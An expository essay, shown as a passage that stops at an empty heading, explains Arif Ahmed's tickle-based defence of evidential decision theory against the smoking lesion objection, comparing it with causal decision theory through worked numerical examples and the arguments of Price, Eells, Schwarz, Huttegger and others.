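# Arif Ahmed's defence of evidential decision theory in medical Newcomb problems

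## The smoking lesion as an objection to evidential decision theory

Evidential decision theory (EDT) holds that the rational choice is the act with the highest expected value, calculated using the probability of each outcome given that you perform the act. Put loosely, the right act is the one you would be happiest to learn you had performed. Its main rival, causal decision theory (CDT), holds that you should choose the act with the best expected effects, and that you should compare acts while holding fixed your beliefs about whatever the acts cannot influence. Defenders of the two theories are called evidentialists and causalists, respectively.

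The two theories agree about most ordinary decisions but seem to disagree about medical Newcomb problems, in which an act is correlated with a disease only because one underlying condition tends to cause both. In the best-known case, the smoking lesion, a lesion causes both smoking and cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. Causalists object that EDT implies that people in this position should give up a harmless pleasure because it is a symptom of something bad. Arif Ahmed answered the objection in a 2005 article in the British Journal for the Philosophy of Science, and more fully in chapter 4 of *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014).

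### How the two theories value an act

Both theories use credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as probabilities. Someone who is 90% confident of rain has a credence of 0.9 in rain. The conditional credence Cr(S | A) is a person's credence in S on the supposition that A is true. It equals their credence in both S and A, divided by their credence in A.

An example in Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* shows why a theory of choice might need conditional credences. A student reasons that she should not study because, whether she passes or fails her exam, she will have had more fun if she did not study. This reasoning is bad because it ignores that studying raises her chance of passing. Suppose she is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she doesn't. She values passing at 1 if she studied and 5 if she didn't, and failing at −8 if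 she studied and −2 if she didn't. The expected utility of studying is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and that of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

EDT applies this calculation to every choice. Let the S's be the possible states of the world, and let U(A & S) be the value of doing A when S is the case. Then, summing over the states:

EDT value of A = Σ Cr(S | A) × U(A & S)

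The classic statement of evidential decision theory is Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965). Philosophers sometimes call the value the theory assigns to an act its "news value". Titelbaum's *Decision Theory* illustrates why with a fan who wonders whether it would be good news that an injured player will be on the field tonight. The fan can use the theory's formula to answer, despite having no say in whether the player plays. Causalists think the formula is wrong because it doesn't distinguish what a person brings about from what a person merely finds out.

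In *Causal decision theory* (1981, reprinted 1988), Lewis put forward a version of CDT that is easy to compare with EDT. It replaces the S's with what he called dependency hypotheses, the K's. Each K is a complete account of how the things you care about depend causally on what you do now.

CDT value of A = Σ Cr(K) × U(A & K)

The only change that matters is the missing "given A". You weight each hypothesis by your present credence in it, and you use the same weights for every act. The student's studying still counts fully in its favour, because on some of her hypotheses she passes if she studies and fails if she doesn't. If an act is only a sign of something, that thing doesn't count for or against the act. Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, instead used credences in statements of the form "if I were to do A, S would be the case", but the differences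 between these versions of causal decision theory don't matter for the smoking lesion.

Newcomb's problem was the first case to distinguish EDT from CDT. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophers in 1969. You face a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box, and you may take either the opaque box alone or both. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. Titelbaum calculates that if you are 99% confident in the predictor, EDT values taking one box at 990,000 and taking both at 11,000. CDT favours taking both, because your choice can't change what is in the opaque box and the transparent box adds $1,000 either way. In the November 2009 PhilPapers Survey of over three thousand philosophers, 31.4% accepted or leaned towards two boxes,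 21.3% towards one, and the rest were undecided or gave some other answer.

### Why critics turned to smoking

Evidentialists can accept that EDT recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. One-boxers nearly always get a million dollars, and many people find it obvious that they chose well. Critics of EDT therefore needed a case with the same structure but a less disputed answer.

The wording that philosophers now tend to quote is that of Egan (2005), in *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory*. Susan is deciding whether to smoke. She knows that smokers get lung cancer far more often than non-smokers, and she knows why: a certain condition tends to cause both. Among people who have the condition, smokers get cancer no more often than non-smokers, and the same holds among people who lack it. Susan would rather smoke than not if she is going to get cancer, and she would rather smoke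 than not if she isn't. Egan thinks it clear that she should smoke, and asks readers to put their theories aside and consider whether they would think themselves irrational for doing so in her place. (Egan was not defending CDT. The same paper goes on to argue that CDT fails too, on other cases.)

The example appeals to causalists for two reasons. First, it needs only a common cause, of which medicine has many, and no superhuman predictor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* therefore offers medical cases to readers who find Newcomb's problem too unrealistic to worry about. Second, people largely agree about it. In *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a commentary on Ahmed's chapter, Schwarz notes that almost everyone thinks abstaining is the wrong advice, whereas Newcomb's original case divides people. A similar case from Huw Price gets the same verdict.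 He imagined a chocolate lover who learns that eating chocolate does not cause migraine, and that both come from an earlier bodily state. Price took this to be good news for the chocolate lover, who now has no reason to give up chocolate, and *Egan and Agents* presents that as the judgement any intelligent person would reach without training in decision theory.

The smoking story began as a real hypothesis. In the 1950s, smokers' much higher rates of cancer became widely known. The statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that smoking might not be the cause, and that a genetic factor might lead people both to smoke and to develop cancer. The hypothesis was wrong, but the tobacco companies promoted it, and Schwarz points out that in doing so they assumed people who believed it would carry on smoking. If the public had reasoned as EDT seems to require, the campaign would have been useless, because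 smoking would have been just as bad a sign as before. Stern calls the imaginary world in which the hypothesis is true "Big Tobacco's Dream".

Philosophers discussed problems with this structure before smoking became the standard example. Nozick's 1969 essay included a medical case, which *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright 2008) retells with a man called Joe. Joe's father is either Stu, who died of an inheritable disease, or Tom, who didn't. The disease is genetically linked to a leaning towards academic life. Joe would like to be an academic, but reasons that if he goes into athletics instead, he is less likely to be Stu's son and so less likely to fall ill. Nozick thought it would be wild to choose a career on that basis. Gibbard and Harper, and then Lewis, supplied the causal theories that explain what is wrong with Joe's reasoning. Egan lists them among those who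 discussed medical and other Newcomb problems. By the time of Brad Armendt's doctoral dissertation, *Rational Decision Theory* (1983), "Fisher's smoking gene problem" was a well-known counterexample, on a par with Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma.

The example depends heavily on the stipulation that Susan is sure smoking is harmless. Schmidtz and Wright observe that someone who merely suspects it is harmless should not smoke, since a small pleasure does not justify the risk of being wrong. Readers know that smoking causes cancer, and they have to set that knowledge aside when they consult their intuitions. Most people who do so still say that Susan should smoke.

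### The argument from dominance

The simplest argument for smoking is that Susan is better off smoking whether or not she has the lesion. In either case, smoking doesn't change her risk of cancer, and she enjoys it. One act dominates another when it does better in every state, so smoking dominates abstaining.

This argument looks like the student's argument for not studying, so a causalist has to explain why it is good here and bad there. The explanation is that dominance reasoning works only if the act does not affect which state is the case. Studying affects whether the student passes, but smoking does not affect whether Susan has a lesion. The evidentialist can instead require that the act give no *evidence* about which state is the case, and then the argument fails in both examples. So dominance alone does not settle the dispute, but the evidentialist still has to explain why evidence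 about a lesion should count against smoking when smoking cannot alter the lesion.

Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* follows Nozick in presenting an argument about Newcomb's problem that also applies to the smoking lesion. Suppose Susan's doctor has a scan that shows whether she has the lesion. A doctor who wants the best for her, and who shares her view that smoking is harmless, will tell her to smoke whether or not the scan shows a lesion. Susan can therefore work out the advice without seeing the scan, and it would be strange for her not to smoke just because she hasn't seen it.

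Lewis argued that EDT commends "an irrational policy of managing the news". Abstaining would give Susan the good news that she probably has no lesion, but it would not affect whether she has one. According to Gallow's *The Causal Decision Theorist’s Guide to Managing the News*, the complaint is that EDT favours acts that bring good news even when they leave the world worse than the alternatives would. Brian Skyrms, quoted by Titelbaum, put it in medical terms as "a futile attempt to manipulate the cause by suppressing its symptoms".

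Skyrms also found a case in which EDT recommends paying a large sum to avoid learning something you would, on the face of it, very much like to know. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem the predictor will show you the contents of the opaque box before you choose, unless you pay $100,000 to keep it shut. Once you have seen the contents, even EDT recommends taking both boxes, because your choice is no longer evidence about what the opaque box contains. Refusing to pay is therefore a sign that you will take both boxes, and hence that the opaque box is empty. Paying and then taking only the opaque box has a news value of about $890,000, so EDT recommends paying.

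### A worked example

The following figures are constructed. They come from no study, and they serve only to show how far apart the two calculations can be.

Of 1,000 people, 200 have the lesion. Of those 200, 160 have an urge to smoke, as do 80 of the other 800. Among people with the urge, 75% smoke, compared with 5% of people without it. The lesion always causes cancer, and nothing else causes it. Cancer has a utility of −100 and smoking has a utility of +1.

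Among people with the lesion, 120 smoke with the urge and 2 without it. Among the rest, the numbers are 60 and 36. That gives:

| | Smoke | Abstain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion | 122 | 78 | 200 |
| No lesion | 96 | 704 | 800 |
| Total | 218 | 782 | 1,000 |

Now suppose that you are one of the 1,000, and that you take your credences straight from this table. Given that you smoke, your credence that you have the lesion is 122/218, or about 0.56. Given that you abstain, it is 78/782, or about 0.10. The EDT values are:

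Smoke: 0.56 × (−100) + 1 ≈ −55

Abstain: 0.10 × (−100) ≈ −10

CDT uses your credence in the lesion before you suppose anything about your choice, which is 0.2, and uses it for both acts:

Smoke: 0.2 × (−100) + 1 = −19

Abstain: 0.2 × (−100) = −20

On the raw rates, EDT favours abstaining by about 45 points, and CDT favours smoking by 1. CDT's margin is 1 whatever the prior probability of the lesion, because the cancer term is the same for smoking and abstaining and so cancels out. EDT's margin depends entirely on the correlation between smoking and the lesion. With these values, EDT recommends abstaining whenever your credence in the lesion would be more than one percentage point higher if you smoked than if you abstained.

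Abstainers in the table do fare better on average, as an evidentialist might point out, but only because fewer of them have the lesion. Among the 200 people with the lesion, smokers get −99 and abstainers −100; among the 800 without it, smokers get 1 and abstainers 0. Schwarz answers the parallel argument about rich one-boxers by noting that people who fly business class are richer than people in economy, but nobody gets rich by upgrading. If all 218 smokers had abstained, 200 people would still have had cancer, and the smokers would have missed something they enjoyed.

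The smoking lesion objection to EDT has two premises: EDT recommends abstaining, and abstaining is irrational. An evidentialist has to reject at least one of them. Ahmed's main reply, the tickle defence, is to dispute the first. The calculation above took its credences from the whole population, but a person deciding whether to smoke can usually tell whether they have the urge. Once they take that into account, their choice may give them no further evidence about the lesion. The bolder reply is to accept that EDT recommends abstaining in some versions of the case, and to argue that abstaining is right in those versions.

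## Ahmed's answer and the arguments behind it

Philosophers had been discussing arguments like Ahmed's 2014 version of the tickle defence since about 1980, and knowing those earlier arguments makes his easier to judge.

### The tickle defence

The smoking lesion story doesn't explain how the lesion causes people to smoke. Presumably it makes them want to, and people can usually tell when they want a cigarette. Philosophers call this feeling the "tickle". It gives people evidence of the lesion before they choose whether to smoke.

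To see what difference this makes, take the 1,000 people from the worked example and separate those with the urge from those without it:

| | Smoke | Abstain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urge, lesion | 120 | 40 | 160 |
| Urge, no lesion | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| No urge, lesion | 2 | 38 | 40 |
| No urge, no lesion | 36 | 684 | 720 |

Suppose you have the urge. You are then one of 240 people, of whom 160 have the lesion, so your credence that you have it is already 2/3. Of the 180 people with the urge who smoke, 120 have the lesion, which is two thirds. Of the 60 who abstain, 40 have it, which is also two thirds. The EDT values are:

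Smoke: 2/3 × (−100) + 1 ≈ −65.7

Abstain: 2/3 × (−100) ≈ −66.7

If you don't have the urge, the lesion rate is 1 in 19 whether you smoke (2 of 38) or abstain (38 of 722). The expected utility is about −4.3 for smoking and about −5.3 for abstaining. Smoking is better by 1 whether or not you have the urge, the same margin as under CDT.

The raw figures suggested the opposite because they mixed the two groups. Of the 782 people who abstained, 722 had no urge to smoke, and their low rate of lesions made abstaining look like evidence of not having a lesion. Someone who has the urge but abstains is not much like them.

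The urge here screens off smoking from the lesion: once you know whether you have the urge, smoking gives you no further evidence about the lesion. In symbols, for someone with the urge,

Cr(lesion | smoke & urge) = Cr(lesion | urge)

By Bayes' theorem, the left side equals the right side multiplied by Cr(smoke | lesion & urge) / Cr(smoke | urge). That fraction is 1 in the example because 75% of people with the urge smoke, whether or not they have the lesion. The example therefore assumes that the lesion promotes smoking only through the urge.

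The assumption has to hold almost exactly. If 180 of the 240 people with the urge still smoke, but 121 of the smokers have the lesion and 59 do not, the lesion rate is 67.2% among smokers and 65% among abstainers. EDT then recommends abstaining, which has an expected utility of −65, against −66.2 for smoking. Any gap of more than one percentage point is enough to produce this recommendation. It is therefore not enough for an evidentialist to show that the urge explains most of the correlation.

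The defence circulated in conversation before anyone worked it out in detail. Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, quotes Brian Skyrms's 1980 remark that the defence "can be pushed very far, but not, I think, far enough". Skyrms had heard it independently from Frank Jackson, Richard Jeffrey, Isaac Levi and David Lewis, who was a causalist.

Ellery Eells developed the tickle defence furthest. *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory* calls him the most thorough defender of the view that EDT always gives the right answer and that CDT is therefore superfluous. A literal tickle is a weak foundation for that view, because many motives don't feel like anything in particular. For example, a lesion might lead people to smoke by making them think that cigarettes look elegant. Later versions of the defence therefore rely on a "metatickle", the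 agent's knowledge of their own beliefs, desires and leanings while they deliberate. If Susan is rational, her choice depends on her beliefs and desires, so a lesion can influence her choice only by influencing them. And if she knows her beliefs and desires, she has already taken the lesion's influence into account.

Jeffrey tried a related repair in the 1983 edition of *The Logic of Decision*. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, group it with the proposals of Eells and Price, as attempts to let the agent reconsider partway through, after learning what they would otherwise have done. Suppose Susan has decided to abstain and is reconsidering. She has already learned whatever her decision can reveal about the lesion. If the act would give her no further evidence, smoking would add only the pleasure, so she would now prefer to smoke. This repair works only if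 the act carries no evidence beyond the decision, and van Fraassen's variant, described below, challenges that assumption.

A critic can stipulate a case in which smoking is correlated with cancer and there is no tickle of any kind. Paul Horwich, whom Price quotes, admitted in 1985 that such cases are easy to invent, but replied that they are as unrealistic as Newcomb's problem and that our intuitions about them therefore carry no authority. The critic turned to medicine to avoid strange predictors, but a lesion that influences choices without influencing motives is just as strange. This seems a fair reply to the claim that the smoking lesion is an everyday case. It is weaker against a critic who thinks a theory of rational choice should get strange cases right too.

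### Price's argument

Huw Price reached the same conclusion in 1986 and 1991 without relying on a felt urge. His example is a chocolate lover, whom *Egan and Agents* calls Coco. Coco's only reason to turn down chocolate would be to avoid the bad news that he is in the pre-migraine state that leads people to eat it.

But that reason would itself explain why he turned it down. People who abstain from chocolate mostly do so because they don't fancy any, which is a sign that they are not in the pre-migraine state. Coco would instead be abstaining to avoid the news. Price appeals here to the principle of total evidence, which is that you should use all the relevant evidence when you judge a probability. Coco knows why he would be abstaining, so he should ask how common the pre-migraine state is among people who abstain *for that reason*. The general rate among abstainers is no guide to this, and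 he has no other figure to go on. Price concludes that Coco should ignore the correlation and eat the chocolate, because it is enjoyable.

In the worked example, the argument is that most of the 782 abstainers, 78 of whom had the lesion, did not want to smoke. Their rate of lesions is therefore weak evidence about someone who would love a cigarette but refuses it because accepting would suggest that they have the lesion. Perhaps none of the 782 abstained for that reason.

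Price's argument requires less self-knowledge than the tickle defence does. Coco only has to know what his reason for abstaining would be, without having to detect a craving or know all his desires.

Price's argument removes only those correlations that depend on why people act. The student from the first section can't ignore the correlation between studying and passing on the grounds that acting on it puts her in a special group. *Egan and Agents* explains that when an act causes a result, the result follows whatever the motive. A student who studies only because studying would be good news still learns the material, so her credence that she will pass if she studies stays high.

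The argument has a gap, however, because EDT recommends smoking only if your credence in the lesion is hardly any higher given that you smoke than given that you abstain. Price has argued that the second credence is unknown, but that doesn't make it close to the first. *Egan and Agents* similarly objects that even if Coco can't tell what abstaining would indicate, he can tell what eating would indicate, because the pre-migraine state is a likely explanation of why he finds chocolate so attractive. The natural guess is that the unknown credence lies between the two general rates, which are 10% and 56% in the worked example. EDT recommends abstaining for almost any value in that range.

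Price's 2011 paper gives a reason to think the two credences are equal. If a random device assigned people to smoke or not to smoke, nobody, causalist or evidentialist, would expect fewer lesions in the group assigned not to smoke. Price argues that a deliberating person should regard their own choice in the same way, as if nothing earlier had settled it. Any correlation that would disappear under random assignment is then irrelevant to the choice. On this view, EDT never implied that anyone should give up smoking, and people who think it did have made a mistake about probability.

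Price argues that Susan should regard her choice as if it were random because, while she is making up her mind, she has an authority over what she will do that no prediction can match. If someone told her that a scan had revealed a lesion and that she would therefore smoke, she could put the cigarette down and prove them wrong. He infers that a free agent can't treat her act as correlated with anything she could, in principle, have found out before deciding, including whether she has the lesion.

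This inference looks too quick. Susan could defy a scan she had seen, but she hasn't seen one, and it doesn't follow that her choice is no evidence of what it would show. Those who already accept that her motives screen off the lesion will agree with Price about the result, but the argument gives anyone who doubts it little reason to change their mind.

### From the 2005 article to the 2014 chapter

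Ahmed seems to have started on the critical side of this debate. Soares and Fallenstein cite his 2005 article, along with papers by Egan and Joyce and a later one by Ahmed, to support their judgement that the repairs proposed by Jeffrey, Eells and Price had been "largely unsuccessful to date". The citation alone doesn't show which of the three Ahmed was criticising, or on what grounds, so we can't assume that the article makes the same argument as the 2014 book. Ahmed and Price also published a joint paper in 2012, so Ahmed was not simply Price's opponent. *Egan and Agents* cites that paper for the point that Coco's reasons would put him in a special subclass.

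Ahmed's 2014 book, *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, covers the medical cases in a chapter called "Realistic cases", alongside economic and other examples. He had little interest in defending EDT against unrealistic cases, and Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, quotes his description of Newcomb's problem as a situation that "never has faced and never will face any real person". In the chapter, Ahmed asks whether there is any realistic case in which EDT and CDT disagree and EDT is obviously wrong. According to *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, the only realistic disagreements he accepts are versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two people does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. EDT recommends cooperating with someone who is likely to choose as you do, and CDT recommends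 betrayal. Neither answer is obviously wrong, so these cases don't refute EDT.

Medical cases would refute it, if EDT really did say to abstain. Ahmed's argument that it doesn't is a version of the tickle defence:

1. The lesion affects whether Susan smokes only by affecting what she believes and desires.
2. Susan knows what she believes and desires when she chooses.
3. So her smoking would give her no further evidence about the lesion.

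The first premise plays the same role as the equal 75% rates in the table. Let B be a full description of Susan's beliefs and desires. If the lesion affects smoking only through beliefs and desires, then among people who fit B, those with the lesion are no more likely to smoke than those without it, so smoking is not evidence of the lesion among them. The second premise puts B into Susan's evidence, which is necessary because EDT uses her credences. Without it, B would screen off the lesion from smoking for an observer who knew her beliefs and desires, but not for Susan herself.

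Given both premises, Cr(lesion | smoke) and Cr(lesion | abstain) both equal Cr(lesion). The EDT formula then becomes the CDT formula, and smoking has the higher expected value because Susan enjoys it. Ahmed gets this result without modifying EDT or claiming that it is sometimes rational to ignore evidence.

The tickle argument doesn't apply to Newcomb's problem, so an evidentialist can accept it and still take one box. Neal defines the problem partly by the condition that nothing you know, including which way you are leaning, should change how reliable you think the prediction of your choice is. The usual statement of Newcomb's problem therefore rules out a tickle, whereas the usual statement of the smoking lesion just doesn't mention one. Price's argument doesn't apply to Newcomb's problem either. *Egan and Agents* points out that practically everyone who takes one box does it for the sake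 of the good news, so doing it for that reason doesn't put you in an unusual group.

Soares and Fallenstein give another case that they think Eells's defence cannot handle. A trading program faces a possible scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who knows whether the scandal is coming, and who can predict the program perfectly, demands $100 million from it only if there is no scandal and the program will pay, or there is a scandal and it won't. When the demand arrives, paying is a sure sign that there is no scandal, so EDT recommends paying, although the payment has no effect on the scandal. Unlike medical Newcomb problems that involve a lesion, this case depends on a prediction of the act itself.

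### Van Fraassen's variant

The first premise faces a challenge that Schwarz traces to Bas van Fraassen. Suppose that the faulty gene, which takes the place of the lesion here, also makes people who intend to smoke more likely to do so. Among people with the same beliefs, desires and intentions, those with the gene would then smoke more often. Even if Susan knew her own mind perfectly, her smoking would still be evidence that she has the gene.

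Ahmed replies in a footnote that in such a case Susan is really deciding whether to *try* to smoke, not whether to smoke, because an intention to smoke may fail for reasons outside her control. Trying to smoke is not a sign of the gene, even if smoking is, so according to EDT she should try.

Another constructed example illustrates the reply. Suppose that the same 180 of the 240 people with the urge try to smoke, 120 with the gene and 60 without it. All 120 with the gene succeed, but 30 of the 60 without it never light up. That leaves 150 smokers, of whom 120, or 80%, have the gene. Of the 90 people who don't smoke, 40 have it, or about 44%. If we treat smoking as an option, EDT assigns it a value of −79 and not smoking a value of about −44, so it seems to recommend abstaining by a wide margin.

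The gene is present in 120 of the 180 people who try to smoke and in 40 of the 60 who don't, so the rate is two thirds in both groups. Trying leads to smoking five times out of six, which gives it a value of about −65.8, 5/6 of a point higher than the −66.7 for not trying.

Schwarz thinks this reply is right. It is well motivated, because a theory of choice should compare the things a person can settle by choosing, and Susan can't settle whether her intention will be carried out. The same reply handles the case of a gene that works like a reflex and makes people smoke regardless of what they have decided.

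Redescribing the option as trying to smoke doesn't deal with every way a gene could bypass someone's motives. The gene might act earlier, on the step from beliefs and desires to the intention. It might, for example, make people impulsive, so that of two people who want a cigarette equally and have the same beliefs about it, the one with the gene is more likely to decide to have one. Trying to smoke would then also be a sign of the gene. The defence has to say, as Eells did, that a rational person's decisions depend only on their beliefs and desires, so impulsiveness makes no difference. That is plausible for an ideally rational Susan. It is less plausible for the smokers and abstainers in her statistics, but this matters less, because the question is whether the gene could be influencing *her* choice in that way. If she is confident that it couldn't, the first premise holds for her. She must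 also know which beliefs and desires she is choosing on, and Schwarz doubts this second premise.

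## Whether agents know their own motives well enough

Critics of the tickle defence mostly attack Ahmed's second premise, that Susan knows what she believes and desires when she chooses. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023) quotes a passage in which Lewis accepts that the defence works for fully rational agents, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But partly rational people also have to make decisions, and some of them, such as those who dither or deceive themselves, can't tell how strong their desires are until they act. Someone who has told herself for years that she can take or leave cigarettes may discover how much she wants one only when she lights it, so for her, smoking is still evidence of the lesion.

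Even a little doubt about one's motives can change EDT's recommendation. Suppose Susan belongs to the population in the worked example and is 90% confident that she has the urge to smoke. Smoking would raise that figure to about 99%, and abstaining would lower it to about 70%. Because the lesion is much more common among people with the urge, her credence that she has the lesion would be about 18 percentage points higher if she smoked, and EDT would recommend abstaining. With these numbers, EDT recommends smoking only if she is at least 99.6% confident that she has the urge, or about 99.9% confident that she doesn't.

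A habitual smoker may well be that confident, since she can judge from her past behaviour as well as from introspection. But urges vary in strength, and if the lesion tends to produce stronger ones, she also needs to know how strong hers is.

### Acting on desires without knowing them

Following Paul Horwich, Ahmed suggests that an agent who didn't know her desires couldn't use EDT at all, because she would have no utilities to put into the formula. In *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, Schwarz calls this suggestion confused. EDT requires Susan to choose the act with the highest expected value, given her actual beliefs and desires, but it doesn't require her to work out what that value is. Someone could always choose as EDT recommends while knowing nothing about her own desires, just as people can speak grammatically without being able to state the rules.

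Schwarz adds that Ahmed's own account of beliefs and desires makes it hard for him to disagree. Earlier in his book, Ahmed treats them as a summary of a person's preferences. He relies on a theorem by Ethan Bolker, which shows how to derive credences and utilities from any set of preferences that satisfies certain axioms. Those axioms don't imply that people know their own credences and utilities.

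Huttegger is more sympathetic to Horwich's suggestion. If we are comparing EDT and CDT as guides to action, we should consider agents who can supply what the theories require, and CDT also requires a lot, including credences about what causes what. This is a reasonable way to compare the theories in general, but CDT requires much less in the smoking lesion case. A causalist only has to know that she prefers to smoke, whether or not she has the lesion. She doesn't need to know how much she wants to smoke, or what that suggests about her health.

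Isaacs and Levinstein (2023), in *Decision Theory Without Luminosity*, agree with Schwarz that decision theories don't require certainty about one's own mind. They point out that nobody can feel the difference between credences of 0.523924357 and 0.523924358. In their version of the medical case, someone offers Susan a Camel cigarette. She knows she would rather smoke any cigarette than none, but she isn't sure whether she prefers Camels to Marlboros. She does prefer Camels, and she thinks people who do are more likely to have the condition that causes cancer, although she isn't sure that she thinks this. Accepting the Camel would be evidence that she prefers Camels, so EDT recommends refusing it.

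Isaacs and Levinstein propose changing EDT. Their "self-confident" version uses the agent's credences conditional on the truth about her own credences, utilities and options, whether or not she knows that truth. Since Susan does prefer Camels, the credences it uses are already conditional on that preference, and smoking provides no further evidence about it. On this theory she should therefore smoke, which is the answer Ahmed wants, and the argument doesn't assume that she knows her own mind. However, Ahmed was defending the original theory, not this new one. Isaacs and Levinstein also admit that their version has strange consequences. A self-confident agent would bet her life to win a nickel that her credences and utilities are exactly what they are, even if she expected to lose.

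### Ahmed's fallback argument

Ahmed has another argument, on pages 96 to 99 of his book, that requires less self-knowledge. It is a reductio: it assumes that EDT tells Susan to abstain, and derives a contradiction. In Schwarz's reconstruction, it goes roughly as follows:

1. Susan knows that smoking would be worse news than abstaining.
2. She also knows that if she abstains, it will be for that reason.
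3. So if she abstains, all she learns is that she abstained because smoking would be bad news.
4. This may show that she tends to follow EDT, but it doesn't show whether she has the lesion.
5. So her choice is not evidence about the lesion, and smoking is not worse news after all, which contradicts step 1.

Step 4 is only about abstaining, but it also has implications for smoking. Susan's present credence in the lesion is a weighted average of her credence given that she smokes and her credence given that she abstains, so if one of these equals the average, the other does too. In this respect the argument improves on Price's, which also relies on the agent's reason for abstaining but leaves the credence given abstaining unknown.

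The argument still requires some self-knowledge, because abstaining for the sake of the news shows both that Susan tends to follow EDT and that her desire to smoke was too weak to outweigh the bad news. She would learn nothing from the second fact if she already knew it, and step 1 implies that she did. To know that smoking is worse news on balance, she has to know roughly how much she wants to smoke compared with how much she wants to avoid cancer.

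Schwarz describes a case, "Smoking Lesion 2", in which an agent, Susan, doesn't fully know her own motives. A gene causes cancer and, separately, an overwhelming desire to smoke. People with the gene would rather smoke and get cancer than avoid both. People without it have at most a weak desire to smoke. Susan doesn't have the gene but doesn't know that. She would slightly prefer to smoke, but she cares much more about avoiding cancer.

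Suppose, for illustration, that Susan's credence that she has the gene is 0.2, that the gene always causes cancer and nothing else does, and that the utilities are the same as before. She believes that everyone follows EDT, so that people with the gene smoke and people without it abstain. Her credence that she has the gene is therefore 1 given that she smokes and 0 given that she abstains. The EDT value of smoking is −99 and that of abstaining is 0, so according to EDT she should abstain. The CDT values are −19 for smoking and −20 for abstaining, so according to CDT she should smoke.

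Step 1 is false in this case. Whether smoking is bad news for Susan depends on what she wants, and for someone with the gene, smoking would be good news on balance, even counting the cancer. Since she doesn't know whether she has the gene, she doesn't know whether smoking would be bad news for her. EDT still recommends that she abstain, because its recommendation depends on her actual desires.

Schwarz isn't fully convinced that the case is coherent, but thinks it looks all right. A contradiction is hard to find, since EDT doesn't imply that people know their own desires. But the case is psychologically odd. Susan could ask herself whether she would accept cancer for the sake of a cigarette, and if she could trust her answer, she would know that she doesn't have the gene and could smoke. So the case needs an overwhelming desire that people can't detect by thinking about it. Schwarz notes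 that many psychological theories allow for unknown motives, but an irresistible craving seems an unlikely example.

The craving has to be irresistible only because cancer is so bad. Suppose the gene instead causes a mild headache, along with a desire for chocolate that is just strong enough to make the headache worth having. People could easily be unsure whether they want chocolate that much. This case has the same structure as Schwarz's and is much easier to believe.

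### Whether deliberation can supply the knowledge

On pages 104 and 105, Ahmed suggests that Susan would learn about her desire while deciding. As she makes up her mind to smoke, she becomes confident that she will, and infers that she wants to. By the time she acts, smoking gives her no new evidence of that desire.

Schwarz replies that this comes too late. Once Susan is certain that she will smoke, she has already decided, and the EDT value of abstaining is undefined because she gives abstaining a credence of zero. Until then, smoking is still evidence that she has the lesion. In the worked example, her credence in the lesion is 56% given that she smokes and 10% given that she abstains. If she becomes 99% confident that she will smoke, her overall credence in the lesion rises to about 55.5%. Smoking would then barely change that credence, but abstaining would still lower it by about 45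 points, to 10%, so EDT would still favour abstaining.

This calculation assumes that the 56% and the 10% stay fixed while Susan deliberates. Defenders of the metatickle deny that they would. On Ellery Eells's account, she calculates the values of her options, notices which way she is leaning, and recalculates with that in mind. In the process, she learns about the desires through which the lesion would influence her, and the two conditional credences move closer together.

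Brian Skyrms modelled this process in 1982 and found that it could stall. In his model, Susan becomes more confident that she will perform whichever act currently has the higher EDT value, and the gap between her conditional credences closes only as she becomes certain what she will do. If she starts undecided, the gap is large, so she leans towards abstaining. This shrinks the gap to one percentage point, where the two acts have equal value. Her confidence then stops changing, and so does the gap, which depends on it. She ends up almost sure that she will abstain, but "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts", as Skyrms said of the corresponding agent in Newcomb's problem.

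Huttegger keeps Skyrms's rule about confidence but lets the gap close independently of it. The model is about Newcomb's problem, but its assumptions carry over to smoking:

- Susan becomes more confident that she will perform whichever act currently has the higher EDT value.
- Her credence in the lesion given smoking and her credence given abstaining move towards each other, however confident she is about what she will do.
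- Once they are equal, they stay equal.
- The changes are continuous, and nothing else affects her deliberation.

The table below follows one deliberation, using invented figures and dividing the continuous process into rounds. Susan starts 50% confident that she will smoke. In each round, her confidence changes by 0.4 percentage points for every point of difference in EDT value, and then that difference halves.

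| Round | Lesion if smoke | Lesion if abstain | EDT advantage of smoking | Confidence in smoking afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 10% | −45 | 32% |
| 2 | 44.5% | 21.5% | −22 | 23.2% |
| 3 | 38.8% | 27.3% | −10.5 | 19% |
| 4 | 35.9% | 30.1% | −4.8 | 17.1% |
| 5 | 34.4% | 31.6% | −1.9 | 16.4% |
| 6 | 33.7% | 32.3% | −0.4 | 16.2% |
| 7 | 33.4% | 32.6% | +0.3 | 16.3% |
| 8 | 33.2% | 32.8% | +0.6 | 16.5% |

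For six rounds, Susan leans further towards abstaining. In the seventh, the gap falls below one percentage point and smoking becomes the better option. From then on, her confidence that she will smoke rises by nearly 0.4 points a round until she is certain.

This answers Schwarz's objection, if the assumptions hold. The correlation becomes too weak to matter while Susan is still only 16% confident that she will smoke, so abstaining is a live option with a well-defined value. Huttegger also has a good reason for departing from Skyrms, because the equal value of two acts is no reason to stop thinking if further thought might reveal something relevant. But Susan has to think for long enough. If she had to act after the fifth round, she should abstain according to EDT.

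### Decisions without a dominant option

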